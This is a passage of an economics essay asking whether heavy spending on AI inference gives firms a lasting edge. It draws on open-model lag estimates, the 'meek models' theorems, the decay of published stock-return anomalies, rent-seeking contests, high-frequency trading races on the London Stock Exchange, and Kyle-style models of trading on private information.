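A small firm also benefits only if providers pass on their savings. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that the cost of producing a token has fallen sharply while providers' margins on inference rose from under 40% to over 70%. Customers are competing for scarce capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for Nvidia's older H100 chips held firm in late 2025, when newer chips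 should have made them much cheaper to rent. Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year. But if demand stays ahead of supply, the price of a result could fall more slowly than the cost of producing it, and leads would last longer.

### How far open models are behind

Open-weight models limit how much a provider can charge, because customers can download one and run it on their own or rented chips. The lag between open models and the best closed ones measures a lead in model quality, not in budget, but it still matters to a heavy spender because it is roughly how long a rival must wait to run an equally good model at cost.

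Several groups have estimated this lag. Epoch AI lists its own estimates since 2025 on its *Open-weight models* page. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in particular.

| Date | Tester | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 |
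| April 2026 | CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | 6 |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 |

The lag shows no clear trend. The AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking, previously between 6 and 10 months, had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025. But every estimate of the current lag is below nine months, which is short compared with the three- or four-year lead that a budget a thousand times larger might give.

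A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in May corresponds to 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put another Chinese model four to six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

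The lag also looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. The model scored 91% on the public GPQA-Diamond science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 99% on a mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

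Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public tests. GPT-5.5 also could not have had a larger lead on the mathematics test, because the maximum score is 100%.

### Measures on which the gap closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) builds a theory on this effect. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The paper compares their models by their error in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly toward a fixed minimum as computation grows.

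The gap widens at first because the leader's computation grows faster, then narrows because the leader has little left to gain while the other developer is still improving. The paper's formula puts the widest gap a little over three years after the two start level, though an older estimate of how error falls with computation puts it at about ten years.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which other measures behave in this way. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better chips and algorithms. P has to be smooth and must never fall as C rises. Two actors start with the same compute C₀. Each year one multiplies it by a and the other by a larger factor, b. The measure is "meek" if, for every b > a > 1 and every C₀,

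P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t → ∞.

A measure is "mighty" if the gap on it does not vanish. The gap need not grow, and may settle at a constant size.

The paper's first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. A score that never falls and has a ceiling must approach a limit as compute grows. Both actors' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same limit and the difference between them goes to zero.

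For example, suppose performance is 1 − C^(−0.3), where C is a firm's effective compute. Two firms start with C at 1, and each year one firm's C triples while the other's grows ninefold.

| Years | Slower firm's score | Faster firm's score | Gap in score | Gap in ln C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.483 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.732 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.963 | 0.16 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 11.0 |

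After ten years, the faster firm has 59,049 times as much compute as the slower one but scores less than 4 percentage points higher. If the advantage depends on ln C, the natural log of compute, instead of the score, the gap grows by 1.1 every year forever.

Other ways of reading the same scores also favour the faster firm. After ten years the slower firm fails 3.7% of the time and the faster firm 0.14%, a 27-fold difference. If each mistake crashes a system or loses a client, that ratio may matter more than the gap in scores. The slower firm also falls further behind in time, because it takes twice as long to reach any given score. It is one year behind after two years and five years behind after ten.

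An unbounded measure can be meek too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that such a measure is meek if and only if P(C) / log log C goes to zero as C grows. (They assume that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

The two firms in the example show why the boundary is there. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are t ln 3 and t ln 9, so the second is always twice the first. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the faster firm stays ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69, on the measure ln ln C. The gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly than ln ln C, but hardly any useful measure grows that slowly, since ln ln C rises only from 1.9 to 3.3 as C goes from a thousand to a trillion.

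A further theorem shows that the classification does not depend on exponential growth in compute. A measure that is meek under exponential growth is also meek when compute grows as a power of time, though the gap then takes longer to close.

Which measure matters depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. That goal is bounded, because no agent can be right more than 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, which has no obvious limit. Over time, the first engineer gains less and less from a more expensive model, while the second keeps gaining.

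### Budgets for inference

Most of this theory is about training. Fogelson and colleagues extend it to two users who run equally good models, where one user's token budget grows faster because that user also spends more each year. The theorem still applies, so if performance is measured by a pass rate, the user whose budget grows more slowly eventually catches up.

People who expect the advantage to fade give the example of a user who makes many attempts at each problem and can check the answers. The share of problems solved at least once often follows the formula log(pass rate) ≈ a·kᵇ, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. Suppose a single attempt solves 10% of the problems and b is −0.5. A firm that can afford a thousand attempts per problem solves 93% of them, and one that can afford a million solves 99.8%. If both budgets become a hundred times larger,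 the shares rise to 99.3% and 99.98%, and the gap between the firms shrinks from about 7 percentage points to about 0.7.

Some measures have levelled off even though they have no ceiling in principle. Game programs eventually stop getting stronger when given more computation per move. More inference has so far brought sharply diminishing gains in the length of tasks that agents can complete.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson reached an even more optimistic result for people who only rent models. They consider a user who always pays one cent per million tokens while the price of running a given model falls ninefold a year. Once that price has fallen tenfold, the user can run a model ten times larger, which typically took about a hundred times as much computation to train. The user soon reaches the largest model available, so the gap closes much faster than it does between developers.

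However, this calculation covers the price of each token, not how many tokens a user can buy. A small firm may be able to afford one answer from the best model in the world but not a million attempts. The 2025 paper addresses this only briefly, arguing that if inference can substitute for training, it should run into the same diminishing returns.

Neither paper settles what happens to profits. The theorems concern how well each actor does a fixed task, but a growing budget can also pay for more tasks, with the same amount of inference on each. An investment fund that forecasts the earnings of 5,000 companies may earn far more than one that forecasts 50, even if their forecasts are equally accurate. Fogelson and colleagues leave this to future work and expect the answer to vary greatly by field.

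They also exclude contests where only rank matters, such as patent races, in which the income gap can stay wide after the performance gap has almost closed.

### What happens once rivals know

A rival spends much less to get the same result if the heavy spender's product or publication reveals the answer, or even where to look. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows where a flaw is, which can otherwise take a large search to find.

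*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) measures how much copying erodes an advantage in finance. It covers 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, it compares the returns from trading on it in three periods: the years the original study covered, the time between then and publication, and the years after publication.

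Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% between then and publication, and 4.2% afterwards. Some of the original returns were probably luck, and McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on what they had read. The strategies with the highest original returns lost the most.

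Later studies found a steeper but less uniform decline. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) also deducted trading costs and found that the average strategy earned just 0.04% a month after publication. But *Anomalies across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) examined 241 strategies in 39 stock markets and found that returns reliably fell after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so publication seems to reduce a strategy's returns only where enough traders find it cheap and easy to use.

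For a firm that hides its use of inference, the fall in a strategy's returns before publication is the better guide to how quickly its advantage would fade. In McLean and Pontiff's data, at least 74% of the original return survived until the strategy appeared in print, and the rest may never have been real. The comparison is rough because other investors may already have been using some of these strategies, and a rival may find a secret strategy independently. But most of the measured decay came after disclosure, which a firm avoids by keeping its use secret.

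### How long the gap can stay open

A theorem about what happens as time goes to infinity doesn't rule out a gap that lasts long enough for a firm to lose its customers. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data on software tasks. They assume that a leading developer and a "meek" one both match GPT-4 in March 2023, and that only the leader increases its spending after that. With the constants in their published code, the gap in success rates on tasks that take a person four minutes never exceeds about 10 percentage points. On four-hour tasks, it reaches about 47 points around the end of 2027 and is still about 8 points in early 2033. They call these stylized estimates rather than forecasts. The gap generally opens later, grows larger and takes longer to close on harder tasks, which are the ones firms would buy large inference budgets for.

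Real followers have done better than this model suggests. In the model, the meek developer's time lag grows every year, whereas open models have stayed three to eight months behind on most estimates. Distillation, which lets a follower learn from the leader's outputs, may explain part of the difference. The developers of open models have also increased their spending.

Some answers lose their value before the price of producing them falls. If a fund spends $10 million to forecast next quarter's earnings, the same forecast may cost $10,000 in three years, but the company will have reported those earnings by then. The fund has to pay again every quarter, and each time a rival can buy a better forecast for $10,000 than it could the quarter before. Because forecast accuracy has a limit, the fund's edge in accuracy should shrink over time, but the fund can make money every quarter in the meantime.

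The theory also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a company can keep some of its improvements secret. The gap then closes more slowly, though it still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared. Firms that use models can also keep their improvements secret. Every customer gets the lower price when a provider cuts its rates, but a firm that has worked out how to organize a thousand agents, or has built an accurate private test for turbine blades, can keep its methods to itself.

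## The case that the spending is a wasteful race: evidence from high-frequency trading

On this third view, large inference budgets mostly buy income that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, so a heavy spender can profit year after year while others lose as much as it gains. The competing firms also spend much of that income on the race itself. The best measurements of such a race come from stock exchanges, but the economic argument is older than electronic trading.

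### Knowing something slightly earlier

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means knowing early what everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather or next quarter's earnings. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material or the design of a lighter turbine blade.

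Hirshleifer imagined a community in which each person has 100 units of corn now and can trade claims to next year's harvest. Next year each will have 200 units if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad, and everyone thinks a good harvest has a 60% chance. A claim to one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of present corn, while a claim to one unit after a bad harvest costs 0.5 because corn will then be scarcer.

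Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Their 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so the claims still sell for 40 units of present corn. That buys 133 more good-harvest claims, and the person will have 333 units next year instead of 200. They can gain even more by speculating, which means putting everything they own, worth 200 units of present corn, into good-harvest claims and then publishing the news. The price of those claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the speculator's wealth rises from 200 to 333.

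If everyone learns the news at the same time, prices change at once and nobody gains, because the amount of corn and everyone's share of it stay the same. The community should therefore pay nothing for information that one member would pay a lot to have alone, and anything that member spends to get it is wasted. Hirshleifer compared this to mining gold to increase the money supply, which only raises prices.

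The result changes when people can act on the information. In a second version, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more units next year, but must choose between a crop that grows only in a good year and one that grows only in a bad year. At the original prices, the bad-year crop is worth more (1.25 units against 0.75), so everyone plants it. If the whole community learns that the year will be good, everyone switches to the good-year crop and has more to eat.

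But a person who learns this secretly still plants the bad-year crop, knowing it will yield nothing, because claims to it sell for more. This person makes a large profit, but the community gets no extra corn. Other people can change their plans only once the news gets out, for example when a speculator publishes it.

The social value of an earnings forecast therefore depends on whether anyone makes a better decision because of it. Few companies would build or cancel a factory because a share price was accurate one day sooner, though a forecast a year ahead might affect that decision. Discoveries can also bring speculative gains of this kind, since the firm that designs the turbine blade could bet against its competitors' shares before announcing it. Economists had mostly worried that inventors do too little research because they cannot capture its full value, and Hirshleifer pointed out that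 speculative gains encourage them to do more.

### How a contest uses up its prize

A firm with no rivals could keep most of the profit from an early forecast. When several firms compete for it, each has a reason to spend more than the others. The standard model of such a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Each firm decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. If the prize is V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects a profit of

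V · x / (x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by V · Y / (x + Y)² dollars, so it pays to keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If all n firms are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends V(n − 1)/n². For a prize of $100 million, this gives:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
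| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

Each firm spends less as more firms join, but the total rises towards the full value of the prize.

The firms would do better if they all agreed to spend less, but each would be tempted to cheat. If two firms each spent $2.5 million, each would expect a profit of $47.5 million. A firm that secretly raised its budget to $13.3 million would win 84% of the time and expect a profit of $70.9 million, while its rival's expected profit would fall to $13.3 million. Undisclosed budgets make such an agreement harder to keep because neither firm can check the other's spending.

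How much is wasted depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. In the earlier example of a patent race for a turbine blade, ten times as much inference made a firm only a fifth faster. With such sharply diminishing returns, two rivals for a $100 million prize would each spend about $2 million instead of $25 million. If the highest spender always won, the rivals' combined spending would on average equal the prize. Races for speed are closer to this extreme, because the first order to arrive takes everything.

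Not all of this spending is wasted from society's point of view. When a firm pays an AI provider, part of the price covers chips, power and labour that others could have used. The rest is the provider's profit, which only moves money from one company to another.

### Sniping an out-of-date quote

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains how stock exchanges create a prize for being first even when nobody has private information. On most exchanges, market makers post a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it. They earn money from the difference, called the bid-ask spread. These exchanges use continuous trading, processing orders one at a time as they arrive.

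Suppose a market maker offers to buy up to 10,000 shares at $99.99 or sell up to 10,000 at $100.01. Latency arbitrage then works as follows:

1. A public signal arrives. For example, the price of stock-index futures jumps in Chicago, which means that the share is now worth $100.06. Ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the signal at the same moment.
2. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is now out of date, so it sends a message to cancel the offer.
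3. The other nine firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. The firms are equally fast, so the market maker has only one chance in ten of cancelling in time.
5. Nine times out of ten, another firm buys 10,000 shares for 5 cents less than they are worth. It gains $500 and the market maker loses $500.

Traders call this sniping. The market maker knows as much as the snipers and reacts just as fast, but loses money because the exchange has to put simultaneous messages in some order. In older theories, market makers lost money to better-informed traders.

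The market maker recovers its losses to snipers by charging ordinary investors a wider spread. Suppose investors make five trades of 10,000 shares between one price jump and the next. They pay half the spread, or 1 cent per share, by buying above the shares' value or selling below it. The market maker collects $500 from them and loses an average of $450 to snipers, so it keeps $50 on average. Each of the nine snipers has a one-in-ten chance of winning $500, so each also makes $50 on average.

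This is an equilibrium because no firm would gain by changing roles. If the spread were wider, snipers would start making markets and undercut each other. If it were narrower, the market maker would do better as a sniper. In the model, the spread s satisfies

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · E[max(J − s/2, 0)],

where λ_invest is how often investors trade, λ_jump is how often public news moves the share's value, and J is the size of the move. The left side is what investors pay and the right side is what the snipers' opportunities are worth. The number of fast firms does not appear. Extra competitors make the market maker less likely to cancel in time, but they also make each sniper less likely to win, and the two effects cancel out.

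A second condition determines how many firms join the race. If staying fast costs each firm c, firms enter until N of them just cover their costs:

N · c = λ_invest · s/2.

In the example, investors pay $500 between jumps, so if speed costs each firm $50 over the same period, there is room for exactly ten. Everything that investors pay through the spread then goes on cables, antennas and engineers. If all ten firms double their speed, the price jumps are just as large and just as frequent, so the spread and the prize stay the same. (This version leaves out private information and the ordinary costs of making a market, which would widen the spread further.)

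### What happened as traders got faster

Budish and colleagues compared the model with trading in two products that track the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract that trades in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which people buy and sell like a share. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but hardly move together at all over a millisecond. When they are briefly out of line, a firm can buy whichever product is cheaper and sell the other.

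The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 by 2011. The median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, and the number of opportunities depended on how much the market moved, not on how fast firms were. Firms therefore had to be roughly fourteen times faster to make the same money. Budish and colleagues estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

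The firms spent heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that cost $300 million and opened in 2010. It followed a straighter route and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon overtook it, because signals travel faster through air than through glass.

### How failed messages reveal a race

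One trade between two products is weak evidence about the whole market. Ordinary exchange data could not measure the rest because they record successful trades and cancellations but not the attempts that came too late. A researcher could see that someone had bought a share, but not whether five other firms had tried to buy it a few microseconds later.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with the complete message traffic of the London Stock Exchange. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to get the data. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

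When a sniper's order or a market maker's cancellation arrives too late, the exchange replies that it could not carry out the request. These failed attempts don't change the list of current offers, so they don't appear in ordinary data, but the message traffic includes both the attempts and the replies. A single clock also stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, which is where the race ends for the firms. Researchers can compare these times to within a microsecond.

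Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders in the same share at the same price and nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade. The time window averaged about 200 microseconds, with an upper limit of 500, and was roughly the time a firm would need to see the result of the first message and react to it. Firms that acted within this window were probably reacting to the same signal and not to each other.

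The average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the study, reports about 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies.

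The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it faster. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

The average race was worth only about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). The signals were imperfect, and about a fifth of races had lost the winner money a second later. But at 537 races a day, the profits come to more than £1,000 a day for each share. Across all 350 companies, profits on this one exchange averaged about £132,000 a day.

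### Who wins and who loses

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares. One of the same six was the first to lose in about 85% of races, so they were mostly racing each other. This fits the theory that the fastest firms sometimes win and sometimes lose while slower firms hardly compete.

The top six firms took more from outsiders than they lost to them. They made about 80% of the successful trades in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that these trades hit, and other firms had posted the rest. Four of the six were mainly snipers, taking five times as much as others took from them. The other two also did a lot of market making.

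Even fast market makers could not always avoid being sniped. In races, the top six lost an average of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on the offers they had posted, against 1.9 for everyone else. The top six tried to cancel in only about 35% of the races that affected their offers, and the others in less than 8%. Aquilina and colleagues guess that most market makers learn that someone has taken their offer before they realize it is out of date.

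### What the races cost investors

To estimate the cost to investors, Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid market makers just over 3 basis points in total for liquidity (being able to trade at once), measured as the gap between the price they got and the middle of the spread. If market makers no longer had to cover losses from sniping, and competition made them pass on the savings, this cost would fall by about 17%.

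The estimate depends heavily on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race:

| Time window | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading volume | Cost to other trading (basis points) | Possible cut in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.22 | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.30 | 9% |
| Main estimate (about 200) | 537 | 21% | 0.53 | 17% |
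| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.92 | 28% |
| 1 millisecond | 768 | 40% | 1.14 | 35% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 1.31 | 42% |

A longer window includes races between less advanced firms, but the later firm is then more likely to have been reacting to something else. No window includes cases where one firm is so far ahead that its rivals see they are too late and never send a message. Aquilina and colleagues regard these cases as falling between public and private signals.

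"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and, if the same rate applied everywhere, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global range for 2018 was $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy, the main estimate was $7 billion. The global figures are rough because they extrapolate from nine weeks of trading in London to exchanges with different rules and competitors. They also leave out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where similar races take place.

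Aquilina and colleagues find that the cost of latency arbitrage is too small for ordinary savers to worry about, but that it adds noticeably to the costs of large investors and brings billions of dollars a year to a small number of firms and their suppliers. They see some truth in both of the claims that open the study, one by the writer Michael Lewis that the market is "rigged" and one by an industry lobbyist that widespread latency arbitrage is a "myth".

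### Evidence from 2026

Researchers were still relying on the London figures in 2026. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found orders arriving within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the study could not confirm this because CME's public data leave out failed attempts. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) instead counts opportunities for latency arbitrage, defined as moments when the middle of the spread moves more than a cent beyond the previous best offer. This method does not need data on failed attempts, but it shows only when a race could have happened.

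Some trading also takes place in dark pools, private venues that do not display their orders and often copy prices from public exchanges. When the copied price is out of date, one side of the trade gets a bad deal. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of such trades 96% to 99% of the time. It also gives figures of about 1,100 microseconds for prices to arrive through the combined public feed in the United States in 2015 and 2016, compared with tens of microseconds for firms that bought data directly from the exchanges. The public feed has since become faster, so these figures may overstate the advantage of a direct feed today.

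A race for speed can reduce profits in some markets, although it did not do so in arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and ETFs from 2005 to 2011. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied cryptocurrency arbitrage that uses a sequence of linked trades. On the exchange Binance, the usual delay between the first and second trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the profit per sequence also fell. The paper suggests that more competition may explain both changes.

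### How long the rent lasts

The industry kept earning rents from the S&P 500 trade, but no firm's speed advantage lasted. A firm that could react in 50 milliseconds would have caught most of the opportunities in 2005 and missed most of them in 2011. It would have had to keep investing in speed to earn the same amount. Greater speed is not a durable advantage as defined here, because the advantage disappears as soon as rivals buy the same speed.

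A firm still gains from being faster than its rivals while its lead lasts. Aquilina and colleagues mention Swedish data in which the faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than the slower ones. Six firms won most of the London races, which suggests that it is hard to join the leaders. If so, those firms may keep some of the rent even after paying for their equipment, unlike in the simple model, where firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit. The London study measured profits before subtracting the cost of speed, so it can't show how much the six firms kept. Some of the money also goes to the exchanges, which sell direct data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own.

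The evidence that the prize persists is fairly limited. Aquilina and colleagues put the UK's total annual prize at between £51 million and £63 million from 2014 to 2018. They calculated those totals by applying the relationship they found in 2015 to each year's trading volume and volatility, so the apparent stability could hide a decline in the profits from each trade. The S&P 500 data do track actual opportunities over several years, but for only one type of trade.

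Such a race would continue even if inference became cheaper. In Tullock's model, how much firms spend depends on the value of the prize and the number of rivals, not on the price of a token. If the price halves, each firm buys twice as many tokens, spends the same amount of money and has the same chance of winning. Falling prices can therefore erode a heavy spender's lead on one problem without reducing what firms spend to be first on the next. This applies only where heavy spenders compete for the same prize, which is not always true of inference.

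### The case for letting firms race

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes markets more efficient and cheaper to use. Aquilina and colleagues agree that replacing human traders with computers brought clear improvements, including lower trading costs. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors could therefore have had most of the benefits of automation without the later race. Budish and colleagues likewise object to how exchanges process orders, not to the use of computers.

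Speed can also help market makers offer better prices by reducing their losses to informed investors. *High‐Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) models a market with several exchanges in which fast firms try to anticipate other people's orders. Suppose an investor who has researched a company begins buying its shares on one exchange. Fast market makers notice and raise their prices on the other exchanges before the rest of the investor's orders arrive. They can then offer everyone a narrower spread, but the investor earns less from the research and has less reason to do it, so prices contain less information.

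Baldauf and Mollner conclude that fast trading involves a trade-off between cheap trading and informative prices. They also find that fast firms make this trade-off worse than necessary, because they use their speed to take other traders' offers as well as to update their own. This inefficiency would remain even if the arms race for speed cost nothing.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) gives the most general defence of paying for early information. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices could not come to reflect what it would have found. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to reward the people who do the research.

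In their model, an investor can pay c to learn part of what determines a share's return, or pay nothing and infer what they can from the price. Investors keep switching between the two until neither does better. At that point,

(uncertainty given only the price) / (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2ac),

where uncertainty means the variance of the return and a measures how much investors dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.22, so people who rely on the price face 22% more uncertainty than people who pay for research. If research becomes cheaper, the ratio moves towards 1 and prices become more accurate. By this argument, cheaper inference should improve share prices, and some profit for the firms that use it is necessary.

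Grossman and Stiglitz's argument is a better defence of research than of sniping. A sniper discovers nothing, because the futures price has already moved publicly and the share price would have followed within a fraction of a second anyway. A firm that spends $10 million on inference to uncover an accounting fraud reveals something investors might not have learned for years. If ten firms each spend $9 million to predict the same earnings announcement a day early, the argument still justifies some reward for the first forecast, but it justifies rewarding the other nine only if they make the price more accurate.

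Economists have not settled how much spending on financial information is too much. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals range from subsidizing information as a public good to taxing every transaction to discourage speculation, and that these policies' effects on welfare remain largely unexplored.

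## Whether heavy spenders find the same things as their rivals

Heavy spending on inference resembles the race for speed in high-frequency trading only if the spenders usually find the same things. If they mostly find different things, each may keep its gain for much longer.

### Public and private signals

A public signal is information that all traders see at once, while a private signal is information that only one or a few hold. Latency arbitrage depends on public signals, so firms doing it can compete only on speed. A firm with a large inference budget can turn public data into a private signal, because anyone can get the data but working out what they imply is expensive.

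An earnings release is a public signal that every fund's model can read within seconds. Extra inference mostly gives a fund a slightly faster or better reading, so this case is close to sniping.

A fund that pays to have a model compare thousands of public company filings can find patterns that funds which haven't run the comparison don't know about. It might learn, for example, that companies which reword a certain footnote tend to report losses a year later. The pattern stays private until another fund runs a similar search, which any fund with the same model and budget could do.

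A drug target (a molecule in the body that a drug could act on) is more likely to stay private. A model can suggest one from published research, but testing it in a laboratory takes months, and a rival with the same idea has to run its own tests. Rivals may also have unpublished results that lead them to other targets.

Anyone can find a flaw in open-source code. The first to find it has private knowledge of it until someone else finds it too, and they all lose their advantage once users install a fix.

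### Why the number of discoverers matters

The standard model of trading on private information comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. A version with one round of trading and n informed traders works as follows:

1. A share's true value v differs from its current price p₀ by a random amount with standard deviation σ_v. All n traders know v.
2. Each of them chooses how many shares to buy or sell. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and their combined orders have standard deviation σ_u.
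3. Market makers see only y, the total of all orders. They compete with each other, so they set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, p = p₀ + λy.

The more a trader buys, the more the price rises against them. If each of the others buys x′ shares, a trader who buys x expects a profit of

x · (v − p₀ − λx − λ(n − 1)x′).

When all the traders are alike, the best choice for each is x = (v − p₀) / ((n + 1)λ). The value of λ that lets market makers break even is (σ_v/σ_u) · √n/(n + 1), and the traders' total expected profit is

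σ_v · σ_u · √n/(n + 1).

The table gives profits as multiples of σ_v · σ_u.

| Traders with the same information | Total profit | Profit for each | Average share of the mispricing that trading removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 91% |

When a second trader has the same information, the total gain falls only slightly, but the two traders split it. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which spends $10 million on an earnings forecast, expects to gain $20 million if nobody else has the forecast. If one rival has bought the same forecast, each firm expects to gain only $9.4 million, less than it spent on inference. If ten firms have it, each expects about $1.15 million. A firm that knew its rival was buying the forecast would not have bought it too, but when both hide what they are doing, both may buy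 it.

Unlike the prize for sniping, the traders' total profit shrinks as more of them learn the same thing, and the investors on the other side of their trades lose less.

Rivals also shorten the time in which a trader can profit. In Kyle's full model, which has many rounds, a lone informed trader buys slowly to avoid giving the information away. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that when several traders have the same information, their trading reveals most of it very rapidly, because each expects a rival to take the profit if they wait. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, they reveal all of it immediately. A fund might trade for months on a pattern in company filings that only it has found, while two funds with the same pattern could use up most of its value almost at once.

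Traders whose information differs compete less fiercely. According to *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009), they may even play a waiting game, each hoping the others will trade first and reveal what they know.

Dridi and Germain (2009), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, worked out what happens in one round when each trader's estimate of v contains a separate error. If the variance of the error is τ times that of v, the total profit is

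σ_v · σ_u · √n · √(1 + τ) / (n + 1 + 2τ).

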